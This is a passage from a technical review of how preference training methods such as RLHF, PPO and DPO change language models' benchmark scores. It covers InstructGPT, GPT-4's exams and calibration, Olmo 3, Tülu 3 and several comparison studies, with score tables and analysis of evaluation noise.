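| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Training with plain PPO lowered the model's score by about 18 F1 points on SQuAD and 13 BLEU points on translation. Both metrics measure how much the model's words overlap with a reference answer.

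The final InstructGPT models came from a variant called PPO-ptx, which adds a term to the PPO objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

This rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text $x$ well. Ouyang and colleagues set the weight $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy generated. With solved examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx regained all of the score lost on SQuAD and about three quarters of what was lost on DROP and translation, and it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Labellers liked PPO-ptx about as much as plain PPO.

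Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well. Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the policy with its reference only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to directly constrain how the model handles reading-comprehension passages. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of inputs.

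Some of the lost points probably reflect changes in how the models phrased their answers. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". The reply "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is right, but only three of its ten words (leaving out articles) match, so its F1 is 0.46, while the bare answer gets 1. The SFT results fit this explanation. SFT cut the DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8 without solved examples in the prompt, but didn't lower it when examples showed the short format. Plain PPO lost 7.5 points even with the examples, so either its phrasing was harder to override or it had lost some real ability. PPO-ptx hardly helped on DROP without examples, scoring only 15.2.

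Other scores rose. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. With one of the three prompts tried, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% for GPT-3 to 75% after PPO. On RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another, accuracy rose from 61% to 71%.

### Models trained on public tasks

To run the comparison in the other direction, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. From each run, the team kept the checkpoint that their reward model scored highest, which should have made labellers judge these models more favourably.

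Fine-tuning GPT-3 on public tasks, as in the FLAN and T0 models, made it more useful than it was with a plain prompt, but no more useful than it was with a well-chosen prompt. Against the SFT baseline, InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons, the FLAN model 29.8% and the T0 model 26.8%. In direct comparisons, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

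RLHF lowered several public test scores while raising labellers' approval, and training on the kinds of task in public tests produced models that labellers liked much less. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of tasks in the public collections, which are weighted towards questions that a script can mark. The evidence that test scores and labeller approval rank the models in opposite orders is incomplete, because the paper does not list test scores for the FLAN and T0 models. Their advantage on such tests is inferred from other research, which consistently finds that this kind of tuning improves results on unseen tasks.

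Preference training accounts for only part of InstructGPT's lead. The SFT baseline, which was not trained on comparisons, also beat FLAN and T0. Win rates are measured against this baseline, which would win 50% of the time against itself. Replacing FLAN's examples with customers' prompts and human-written answers therefore raised the win rate by about 20 points, and RLHF raised it by another 23.

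### Whether larger models lose less

Two Anthropic papers from the same period found that the drop in test scores depended on model size. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) steered models towards helpful behaviour with a long prompt of sample conversations, and also fine-tuned models to act as if the prompt were there. The benefits grew with model size, and large models' scores on other tests dropped little. Neither technique uses human comparisons, so the result shows more about how behaving like an assistant affects scores than about how preference training does.

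Bai and colleagues (2022) used RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their small models lost accuracy on a range of tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt had no solved examples and stayed about level when it did, as expected if the training elicits abilities the models already have.

For InstructGPT, by contrast, plain PPO lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's scores more than those of the two smaller models on all four tests in the table above, when the prompt included solved examples. On SQuAD, scores fell by 10.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion. The two companies used different base models, preference data and tests, so the results don't show why the patterns differed, but they do show that larger models don't reliably avoid losses.

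### GPT-4's exams and its calibration

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reports that the base model, before any RLHF, scored 86.4% on MMLU and 92.0% on GSM8K. OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set in the pretraining data. To compare the model before and after RLHF, OpenAI instead used the multiple-choice sections of exams written for people. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, so OpenAI concluded that RLHF does not substantially change what the model can do.

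Individual exams moved much more than the average. The last column below converts the published percentages into numbers of questions.

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5 |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |
| AP Physics 2 | 45 | 62.2% | 71.1% | +4 |
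| AMC 12 (mathematics contest) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −34 |
| Sommelier theory, three levels combined | 979 | 82.1% | 84.5% | +23 |

Most of these changes are too small to interpret. The 13-point fall in microeconomics amounts to four questions. In its check for leaked questions, the same report lists the RLHF model at 76.0% on the LSAT, apparently from a run with image input. Running the exam again might therefore change the score by nearly as much as RLHF did.

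The 3.1-point fall on the medical exam is harder to dismiss as chance. It is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent samples, and the real uncertainty is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions. The average gives each exam equal weight, so 25 contest problems count as much as 1,080 medical questions. RLHF may have slightly lowered GPT-4's accuracy on medical questions and raised it on wine questions, and neither change would be visible in the average.

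The method also left little room for preference training to raise the scores by drawing out abilities the base model already had, because OpenAI put solved questions with written explanations in the prompt and both models wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. Someone who asked the base model the same question without that help might get a much worse answer, and the comparison would not show this.

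On TruthfulQA, the GPT-4 base model scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5. RLHF then raised its score substantially, as it had for InstructGPT. OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

RLHF clearly damaged GPT-4's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives 80% probability, about 80% are right. OpenAI tested this on a subset of MMLU, using the probabilities of the letters A to D. The base model was close to perfectly calibrated, and the model was much worse after training. An MMLU score doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on which letter gets the highest probability. For example, if the base model gives its top letter 60%, then under the formula for $\pi^*$, a reward advantage of $2\beta$ for that letter would raise it to 92%. The answer and the score would stay the same, but the model would be far too confident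 if it were right only 60% of the time.

Some information about uncertainty remains after preference training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) had models state a probability in their written answers. GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after a standard correction that rescales the token probabilities. The written figure matters more to someone chatting with the model, since the interface normally doesn't show token probabilities.

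### Scores after each stage

A finished model has gone through SFT as well as preference training. Some open projects publish scores after every stage, which lets readers separate the effects of the two. *Tulu 3* (2024) does this for models built on Llama 3.1, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does it for models that the Allen Institute for AI and its partners trained from scratch. Olmo 3 has "Think" models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, and "Instruct" models, which answer directly.

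Harder tests have largely replaced GSM8K in these tables. An intermediate version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct already scored 91.1% on GSM8K, and the stage tables instead use MATH, a set of school competition problems. In Nvidia's 2024 report on Nemotron-4 340B, GSM8K scores rose by a few points over several rounds of preference training, while MMLU scores barely moved. But Nvidia chose some of the preferred answers by checking them against known solutions, including those to GSM8K's training problems, so part of the training directly rewarded correct answers.

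Every preference stage in the table uses DPO except that of EngGPT2, a 2026 model. Its developers call the stage APO, which appears to be anchored preference optimisation, a relative of DPO. AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected win rates. The last stage is RLVR for Tülu 3, while for Olmo 3 it combines checked answers with chat prompts whose responses a language model scores.

| Model | Test | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
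|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | MMLU | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| | MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| | MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| | MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
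| Olmo 3 Think 32B | MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| | MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| EngGPT2 | MMLU-Redux | 73.2 | 75.5 | – |
| | MMLU-Pro | 50.7 | 57.3 | – |
| | AIME 2026 | 53 | 70 | – |

In the models that answer directly, preference training raised every score, with MMLU up by 2 to 4.4 points, MATH by 12 to 14.5 and AlpacaEval by 21.5 to 27.5. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, which measures a judge's preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert likewise writes that the preference stage of the Tülu 3 recipe "substantially boosts the chattiness" of the model, meaning its results on the Arena and AlpacaEval, while also improving other skills.

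The Think models also gained on AlpacaEval, but their MMLU scores didn't change. Elicitation would explain the contrast, because the MMLU tests let a model write out its reasoning before it picks a letter, and a Think model already does that at length. Ettinger and colleagues observed that preference training made answers longer, and that the extra length helped on reasoning tasks.

Elicitation does not explain all of the gains, however. On the 2025 AIME contest, where the Think models had more room to improve than on MATH, preference training added 5.1 points at 7 billion parameters and 4.5 at 32 billion. Ettinger and colleagues then gave the 7-billion-parameter model up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, and the version with preference training still solved more problems at least once than the SFT version. They conclude that the training extended what the model could solve, though two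 years of the contest contain only 60 problems.

Recall also changed, which elicitation would not lead us to expect. On PopQA, a test of facts about often obscure subjects, preference training raised scores by 4 to 5 points in all four Olmo models, and reinforcement learning then lowered them in all four. This may be partly because the listed metric, exact-match recall, seems to credit any answer that contains the right name, and a longer answer has more chances to contain it.

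#### Where the "preferences" came from

The gains in mathematics look less surprising given how Ettinger and colleagues built their preference data. For the Think models, the preferred answer in each pair came from Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected answer came from a version with 0.6 billion. No person or judge model compared the two. The Instruct data used the same method and added pairs that a GPT model had judged. About a tenth of the prompts in each set were mathematical.

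A model fifty times larger gets far more mathematics problems right, so the preferred answer in these pairs is more likely to be correct, almost by construction. This makes the covariance in the covariance rule strongly positive. Training on such data is a good way to raise accuracy, but the results are weak evidence about what would have happened if ordinary people had chosen between the answers.

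When Ettinger and colleagues gave the Think SFT model more supervised training on Qwen3 32B's answers, its performance got worse. Answers from Qwen3 32B helped when each was paired with a much weaker answer, so the gains did not come from simple imitation either.

#### What the last stage changed

In the Instruct models, reinforcement learning raised MATH scores by 7 to 8 points and left MMLU scores unchanged or a point lower. AlpacaEval scores fell by 2.4 points in the smaller model and 9.9 in the larger, even though the training mix included general chat.

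The scores diverged in the same way when Ettinger and colleagues trained the largest Think model for longer. They extended its reinforcement learning from the 750 steps behind the table's scores to 2,300 steps, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. MMLU rose another point to 86.4 and AIME 2025 rose from 72.5 to 78.1, but AlpacaEval fell from 74.2 to 69.1. That was its score after SFT, so the model lost all it had gained on AlpacaEval in the preference stage. The smaller Think model didn't follow this pattern, gaining 3 points on MMLU and 1.5 on AlpacaEval in its last stage.

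*EngGPT2* (2026) credits preference training with its largest improvements, which were 6.6 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options, and 17 points on AIME. AIME has 30 problems a year, and the published scores match 16 and 21 correct answers, so the AIME gain may amount to five problems. The paper says the earlier supervised fine-tuning stage had only a marginal effect on MMLU-Pro and on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, but MMLU-Redux rose by 6.4 points at that stage, compared with 0.3 for MMLU-Pro. The comparison includes no preference measure, so it can't show whether people would have noticed an improvement.

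### Why a stage may not deserve its gain

Each stage in a stage table starts from the model that the previous stage produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that a single sequence therefore can't separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages. To address this, the study, which examined models' values, used five training sequences, including DPO before reinforcement learning and DPO after it.

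Ettinger and colleagues ran a similar, smaller experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Think model, using 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning starting from the SFT model and from the DPO model.

| Training | MMLU | AIME 2025 | GPQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.9 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 70.1 |
| SFT, DPO | 74.8 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 72.7 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | 77.4 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 71.9 |
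| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 74.1 |

The MMLU gain clearly came from reinforcement learning, which added about 3 points with or without DPO. On AIME, DPO and reinforcement learning each added about 5 points alone but only 6.6 together, so the gain attributed to reinforcement learning depends on whether DPO came first. Each row is one training run evaluated once, and the two reinforcement learning runs used differently filtered data, so differences of a point or two in this table are unreliable.

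A stage can also change several things at once. In Olmo 3, the prompts, the models that wrote the answers and the training method all changed between SFT and DPO. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a sequence that no longer fits the three-stage pattern: distillation from another model, DPO, two rounds of reinforcement learning, more SFT, then a third round of reinforcement learning. The late SFT stage also doubled the length of text the model could handle, from about 65,000 tokens to 131,000, and a single column of scores reflects both changes. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight stages and reports each one's effect on the benchmarks it targeted. This is a reasonable way to check that a stage worked as intended, but it wouldn't show losses on other benchmarks.

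Evaluation noise is a smaller problem for MMLU than for the preference measures. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated 14 models three times each and found a typical standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU, 0.25 on MATH and 1.24 on AlpacaEval. The MMLU gains of 2 points or more are therefore too large to be explained by randomness in sampling the answers. However, the study retested finished models, and retraining a model from the same starting point could change its scores more than retesting does.

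Developers also choose which version of a model to report, often using the same tests that appear in the table. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and amounts of preference data and compared the results on their development tests. As they added preference data, the AlpacaEval score peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while the AIME score was still rising. The reported effect of preference training on each test therefore depends partly on how much preference data the developers chose to use.

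Ettinger and colleagues deliberately gave up some accuracy in the Instruct models. They limited the difference in length between preferred and rejected answers in chat data to 100 tokens, which made the trained model more concise but lowered its scores on MATH and AIME compared with a version without the limit. In informal trials, the team's own testers almost always preferred the shorter, more direct model, so the team kept it. After reinforcement learning, it also scored higher than the wordier version on the benchmarks. They suspect that, at least in the 7-billion-parameter model, shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed for each response during that stage.

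## Experiments that vary the preference data and the algorithm

Developers usually change the data and the method together, so you can't tell from their before-and-after scores which one mattered. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied them one at a time. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained with SFT, and used DPO to train a separate copy on each of 14 public preference datasets.

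### Fourteen datasets, one starting model

The datasets ranged from about 7,000 pairs to 500,000. In some, people had picked the better answer. In others a language model had picked it, or the choice came from votes on web posts. Ivison and colleagues ran 11 tests on every trained model and grouped the scores into six categories. "Factuality" is MMLU alone. "Reasoning" averages GSM8K and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. "Instruction following" averages two versions of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 is the judge, and IFEval, in which a script checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as a minimum length. These are the results for seven of the datasets:

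| Training data | Pairs | Instruction following | MMLU | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 44.2 | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 45.4 | 54.7 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 50.8 | 55.4 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 50.7 | 55.7 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
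| StackExchange | 500,000 | 44.6 | 55.7 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 47.8 | 55.3 | 47.8 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 60,908 | 51.1 | 55.6 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 92.1 |
| UltraFeedback, fine-grained | 60,908 | 52.8 | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 |

Across all 14 datasets, the MMLU score stayed within 0.7 points of the SFT model's, while instruction following rose by up to 8.6 points and truthfulness by up to 12.7. Ivison and colleagues conclude that preference training is good at teaching style and chat behaviour but poor at teaching new facts. Their scoring method also matters. They used MMLU's original scoring by letter probabilities, so the model couldn't reason in writing before answering. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models that gained 2 to 4 points on MMLU from preference training could write before they chose a letter.

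Part of the gain in instruction following comes from learning to match GPT-4's preferences, since GPT-4 both supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback and judged AlpacaEval. That can't explain all of the gain, because the two Chatbot Arena datasets contain votes by human visitors and still raised the instruction-following category by about 6.5 points.

### Three datasets and the reasoning score

HH-RLHF is the set of human comparisons that Anthropic published with its 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants. Training on all of it lowered the reasoning score from 47.8 to 46.0 and raised the instruction-following score by only 1.2 points. When Ivison and colleagues repeated the run on a subset of 60,908 pairs, the reasoning score fell only to 47.6. Either the loss grows with the amount of this data or the original drop was partly due to chance. Experiments in 2026 found larger losses from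 the same dataset.

Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes instead raised the reasoning score to 50.4, but it lowered coding from 45.1 to 37.7 and safety from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. The coding score counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts passes, so the drop could mean that the model writes worse programs or that its ten attempts have become more alike. Training on the 2023 votes from the same website raised coding slightly. Knowing that a dataset contains human preferences is therefore not enough to predict how it will affect a benchmark score.

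Fine-grained UltraFeedback did best on reasoning, at 50.9, and on the average of all six categories. Its raters scored each answer separately on several qualities, and the average of those scores determined which answer was preferred. Choosing the preferred answer by the same dataset's single overall score gave 48.8 on reasoning. PRM800k, which pairs a correct mathematical solution with an incorrect one, reached only 49.7, though it is a much smaller dataset.

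Ivison and colleagues also split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the answers. Training on 10,000 prompts with answers from the strongest models, including GPT-4, gave a reasoning score of 46.5, compared with 48.5 for answers from middling models and 47.3 for answers from the weakest. Better answers in the training data evidently didn't produce better reasoning. A possible reason, based on the covariance rule, is that if nearly every answer in the strong group was correct, the choice between them would have depended on other qualities, and the training would have contained little information about correctness.

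Most of these differences in reasoning are too small to trust individually. Every GSM8K score in the paper is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that the team ran 200 of the test's 1,319 problems. A score near 50% on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which alone gives the reasoning average a standard error of about 1.8 points. Comparing two models on the same problems reduces the error somewhat, but HH-RLHF's loss of 1.8 points and even UltraFeedback's gain of 3.1 could be largely due to chance. The changes in truthfulness, safety and instruction following are large by comparison and appeared with several datasets.

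### PPO and DPO on the same data

To compare DPO and PPO, Ivison and colleagues used five preference datasets and cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. For each dataset, they trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and took PPO's prompts from that dataset. Both methods therefore learned from the same labels, but only PPO also trained on answers the model generated during training.

| Dataset | Reasoning, DPO | Reasoning, PPO | Instruction following, DPO | Instruction following, PPO |
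|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 | 48.6 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| UltraFeedback, fine-grained | 50.9 | 52.0 | 52.8 | 54.4 |

PPO's average advantage on reasoning was 1.3 points, but it falls to 0.3 without the Nectar dataset. PPO also led by 2.9 points on coding and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness, while MMLU scores differed by 0.1. Averaged over the six categories, PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.7 points overall.

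The paper gives two scores for what it describes as the same set-up, PPO trained on UltraFeedback. The overall average is 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in an appendix on training speed. This half-point difference suggests how much repeat runs can vary, and it is nearly as large as PPO's average lead. A small PPO advantage is plausible because the direction is consistent across five datasets, but a developer choosing between the methods for one dataset couldn't count on it.

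The choice of prompts had a bigger effect on mathematics. With a large reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, PPO raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. The reward model scored the solutions without an answer key. This is much better evidence than the dataset comparison that a preference score can improve accuracy, though the prompts had to match the test. With a smaller reward model, mathematical prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback's general ones, probably because the reward model hadn't learned to score those kinds of answer. Adding mathematical and coding prompts to the general pool didn't consistently improve either skill.

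Longer training also affected the two goals differently. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO for three passes over the prompts instead of one, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving, but GSM8K peaked at the end of the first pass and IFEval peaked halfway through it. MMLU stayed about level. Weakening the KL penalty had a similar effect, with AlpacaEval 2 scores highest at the weakest penalty and GSM8K scores falling.

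### Is the gain in mathematics a gain in showing the working?

Ivison and colleagues noticed that their PPO models were far more likely than their DPO models to write out their reasoning on math problems, even without worked examples in the prompt. They suggest that this may explain PPO's better reasoning scores, which would make the improvement a clear case of elicitation.

This is hard to apply to the paper's own GSM8K results, because the test prompt included eight worked examples, which should get almost any model to write out its steps. If the DPO models did so too, the habit of writing out steps can't account for much of the difference between the scores. The paper doesn't report how often each model wrote out its steps during the test.

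Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give a more direct comparison, although they were studying something else, namely whether RLHF makes models state too much confidence in their answers. They tested an SFT version of Llama-3-8B before and after PPO, once with an instruction to give only the answer and once with an instruction to explain each step first. The percentages of correct answers were:

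| Test | Answer only, SFT | Answer only, PPO | With steps, SFT | With steps, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.2 | 11.0 | 54.8 | 73.9 |
| Object counting | 48.3 | 49.1 | 54.0 | 63.4 |
| MMLU, four professional subjects | 48.0 | 50.5 | 42.4 | 46.4 |

The 19-point gain on GSM8K is about ten standard errors, so the choice of problems can't explain it. The fall in the answer-only score is 16 problems out of 1,319, too small to distinguish from no change. Object counting shows the same contrast. PPO evidently improved the model's written working, but not its ability to do arithmetic without writing out the steps.

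On the professional MMLU subjects, writing out the steps lowered accuracy before and after PPO. These subjects include law and medicine, where step-by-step reasoning helps less if you don't know the rule or the drug. PPO still added a few points whether or not the prompt asked for steps, so writing them out doesn't explain every gain in the table.

#### What else could explain it

Both versions of the model were told to explain their steps, so it would be wrong to attribute the 19 points simply to the model starting to show its working. The SFT model may have ignored the instruction more often, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

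Sampling could account for some of the gain. Leng and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, so the model picked each token in proportion to its probability and sometimes picked an unlikely one. PPO tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers, so it should reduce the errors that unlikely tokens cause. Suppose a solution has ten steps and any such error ruins it. If the chance of an error at each step falls from 5% to 3%, accuracy rises from about 60% to 74%, even if the model's most likely next step stays the same. An answer-only score would hardly benefit, because the model's most likely answer is usually wrong in that setting. The same mechanism could produce the small gains on multiple-choice questions. Rerunning the test with the most probable token chosen every time would show how much of the improvement remains.

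Another possibility is that PPO trained the model directly on problems like those in GSM8K. The run used 20,480 prompts drawn at random from a public collection, and it scored the responses with a ready-made reward model trained on a mixture of datasets. Leng and colleagues don't list the contents of the prompt collection or the reward model's datasets. If both included a lot of school mathematics, PPO may have rewarded the model for solving such problems correctly.

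The gain also did not appear in a second model, Mistral-7B, where PPO moved the GSM8K score with written steps from 57.9% to 58.0%. Compared with the Llama run, this one used a learning rate one fifth as high, a KL penalty five times as strong and a different reward model. Its score on MT-Bench, a judged test of conversation, also rose less, from 7.65 to 7.84 out of 10, compared with 7.34 to 8.00 for Llama. Mistral may simply have been trained less aggressively, so the result doesn't settle whether the effect depends on the model.

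#### The same models, tested two ways

Leng and colleagues also tested a DPO version of Llama-3-8B and the SFT model it started from. These appear to be the same two models that Meng, Xia and Chen tested in *SimPO* (2024), a paper on a simpler alternative to DPO. The two papers report opposite effects on GSM8K:

| How the test asks for the answer | SFT | DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 7.7 | 8.3 | +0.6 |
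| Instruction to explain each step | 32.6 | 57.7 | +25.1 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 46.3 | 38.7 | −7.7 |

The first two rows come from Leng and colleagues and the last from Meng and colleagues. The papers also differ in their scoring. Leng and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the written solutions with the answer key, while Meng and colleagues followed a public leaderboard's procedure. Even so, the question "does DPO improve mathematics?" probably has no single answer for this model.

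Elicitation explains part of the table. The SFT model already scored 46% when given solved examples, so an instruction alone left some of its ability unused, and after DPO the model did much better with the instruction alone. Elicitation doesn't explain why the DPO model did worse with examples than without them. Meng and colleagues suspect the training data and settings, along with a mismatch of chat templates, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Chatbot users usually type a request without solved examples, so the 25-point gain without examples is probably closer to what they would notice.

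### Newer algorithms and newer models

DPO has dozens of variants. Meng and colleagues compared nine methods, including DPO and their own SimPO, on four starting models. SimPO drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, so that length has less influence. Of the 36 resulting models, 33 had an MMLU score within 1.5 points of the SFT model they were compared with. GSM8K scores fell in 29 of the 36, sometimes by a large margin. The instruction-tuned Llama-3 fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO and to 50.7% with SimPO. These scores all come from prompts with five solved examples, so they are uncertain for the same reason as the last row of the table above.

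Two methods from 2025 produced large gains in scores from LLM judges. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that DPO pushes the probabilities of two answers apart even when both answers are good. Its example asks how long a printer that produces 17 pages a minute will take to print 200 pages, to the nearest minute. Both answers correctly say 12. After DPO, the log-probability of the preferred answer had dropped from −14.3 to −121.5, and that of the rejected one from −43.4 to −443.2. Training had widened the gap, which lowers the DPO loss, but it had also made both correct answers much less likely.

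MaPPO multiplies the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by the difference between the two answers' reward scores, so when the scores are close, training pushes only slightly against the rejected answer. In the printer example, the preferred answer ended at −10.4, a little more likely than before training. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, MaPPO had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 30.6%, compared with 18.2% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical queries, it scored 18.4, compared with 14.2 for DPO. The 12-point difference in win rate is much larger than the 1.2-point variation that Ettinger and colleagues saw when they retested models on AlpacaEval.

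Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, question the Bradley–Terry formula because it can't represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and people with different tastes can have such preferences as a group. They treat training as a game between two policies and look for one that no other policy would beat more than half the time. In each round, the model learns from comparisons between its own answers, and the method uses the previous round's win rates as a forecast for the next. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was higher than the strongest rival's by 21.2% with one starting model and 9.9% with another, in relative terms. For example, if the rival's win rate were 40%, a 21.2% improvement would bring it to 48.5%.

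These gains show that the choice of algorithm can greatly affect a judge's scores. They don't measure accuracy, and the longer PPO runs by Ivison and colleagues are a reason not to infer accuracy from a judge's scores.

#### Repeated runs

Few studies that compare algorithms repeat their training runs, so small differences between algorithms are hard to interpret. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) compared several DPO variants without repeated runs or a correction for the number of comparisons, as Li (2026) points out in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*. Li trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters using DPO and 19 variants of it, with five random seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, so the model was trained on problems like those in the test rather than on human preferences.

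DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so two runs of the same method would typically differ by two or three points. None of the 19 variants was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. ORPO, which adds an imitation term to the preference loss, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO but missed the strict significance threshold that Li set to allow for 19 comparisons. With five runs per method, the experiment could easily have missed real differences of a few points, so it doesn't prove that the other variants are equivalent to DPO.

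The noise estimate is uncertain. Li found that a bug in the training software left the random seed unused in many runs, so supposedly separate runs were identical. After the fix, three DPO runs had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. SimPO remained about 10 points behind DPO, so its deficit at this size appears real.

The order reversed with a 7-billion-parameter model. SimPO scored 85.8%, DPO 83.9% and SFT 76.4%, compared with 75.8% before training. Repeats at this size gave identical results, probably because of the same fault, so each figure is in effect a single run. Much of SimPO's lead over SFT also came from how the answers were formatted. The main script accepts answers only in a set format. Li also ran a more flexible script, which gave SimPO about 81% and SFT about 80%, narrowing the gap from more than nine points to less than one. Format mattered even more for the 3-billion-parameter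 model, which scored 10.7% with the strict script and 62.9% with the flexible one before any of this training.

The algorithms produced nearly identical scores on tests other than GSM8K. Five versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored within 0.6 points of one another on MATH, though their GSM8K scores spanned 19 points. No method raised or lowered the average score on three general tests of science and common sense by more than 0.3 points.

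Results from a newer model suggest that the choice of algorithm can still matter outside GSM8K. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, includes two runs each of SimPO and KTO, which learns from individual answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. All four runs used Qwen3.5-9B, and the two runs of each method shared an SFT starting point and preference data. SimPO scored 57.2% both times, and KTO scored 47.8% and 50.3%. The gap between the methods is several times the gap between the KTO runs, but any difference in the methods' training data could also contribute to it. On one group of 200 questions, however, the two KTO runs, which differed only in their seed, were 13 correct answers, or 6.5 points, apart.

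## Experiments on what causes the losses and what reduces them

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured what a small model lost during RLHF. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B, partly because its pretraining data is public, and trained it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons after a first round of SFT. Their main algorithm was simpler than PPO. In each cycle, the model writes 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picks the best answer to each prompt, and the model trains to imitate those answers.

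As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so RLHF's effect on them depended on when training stopped. Lin and colleagues did not test MMLU or GSM8K.

### Averaging the weights

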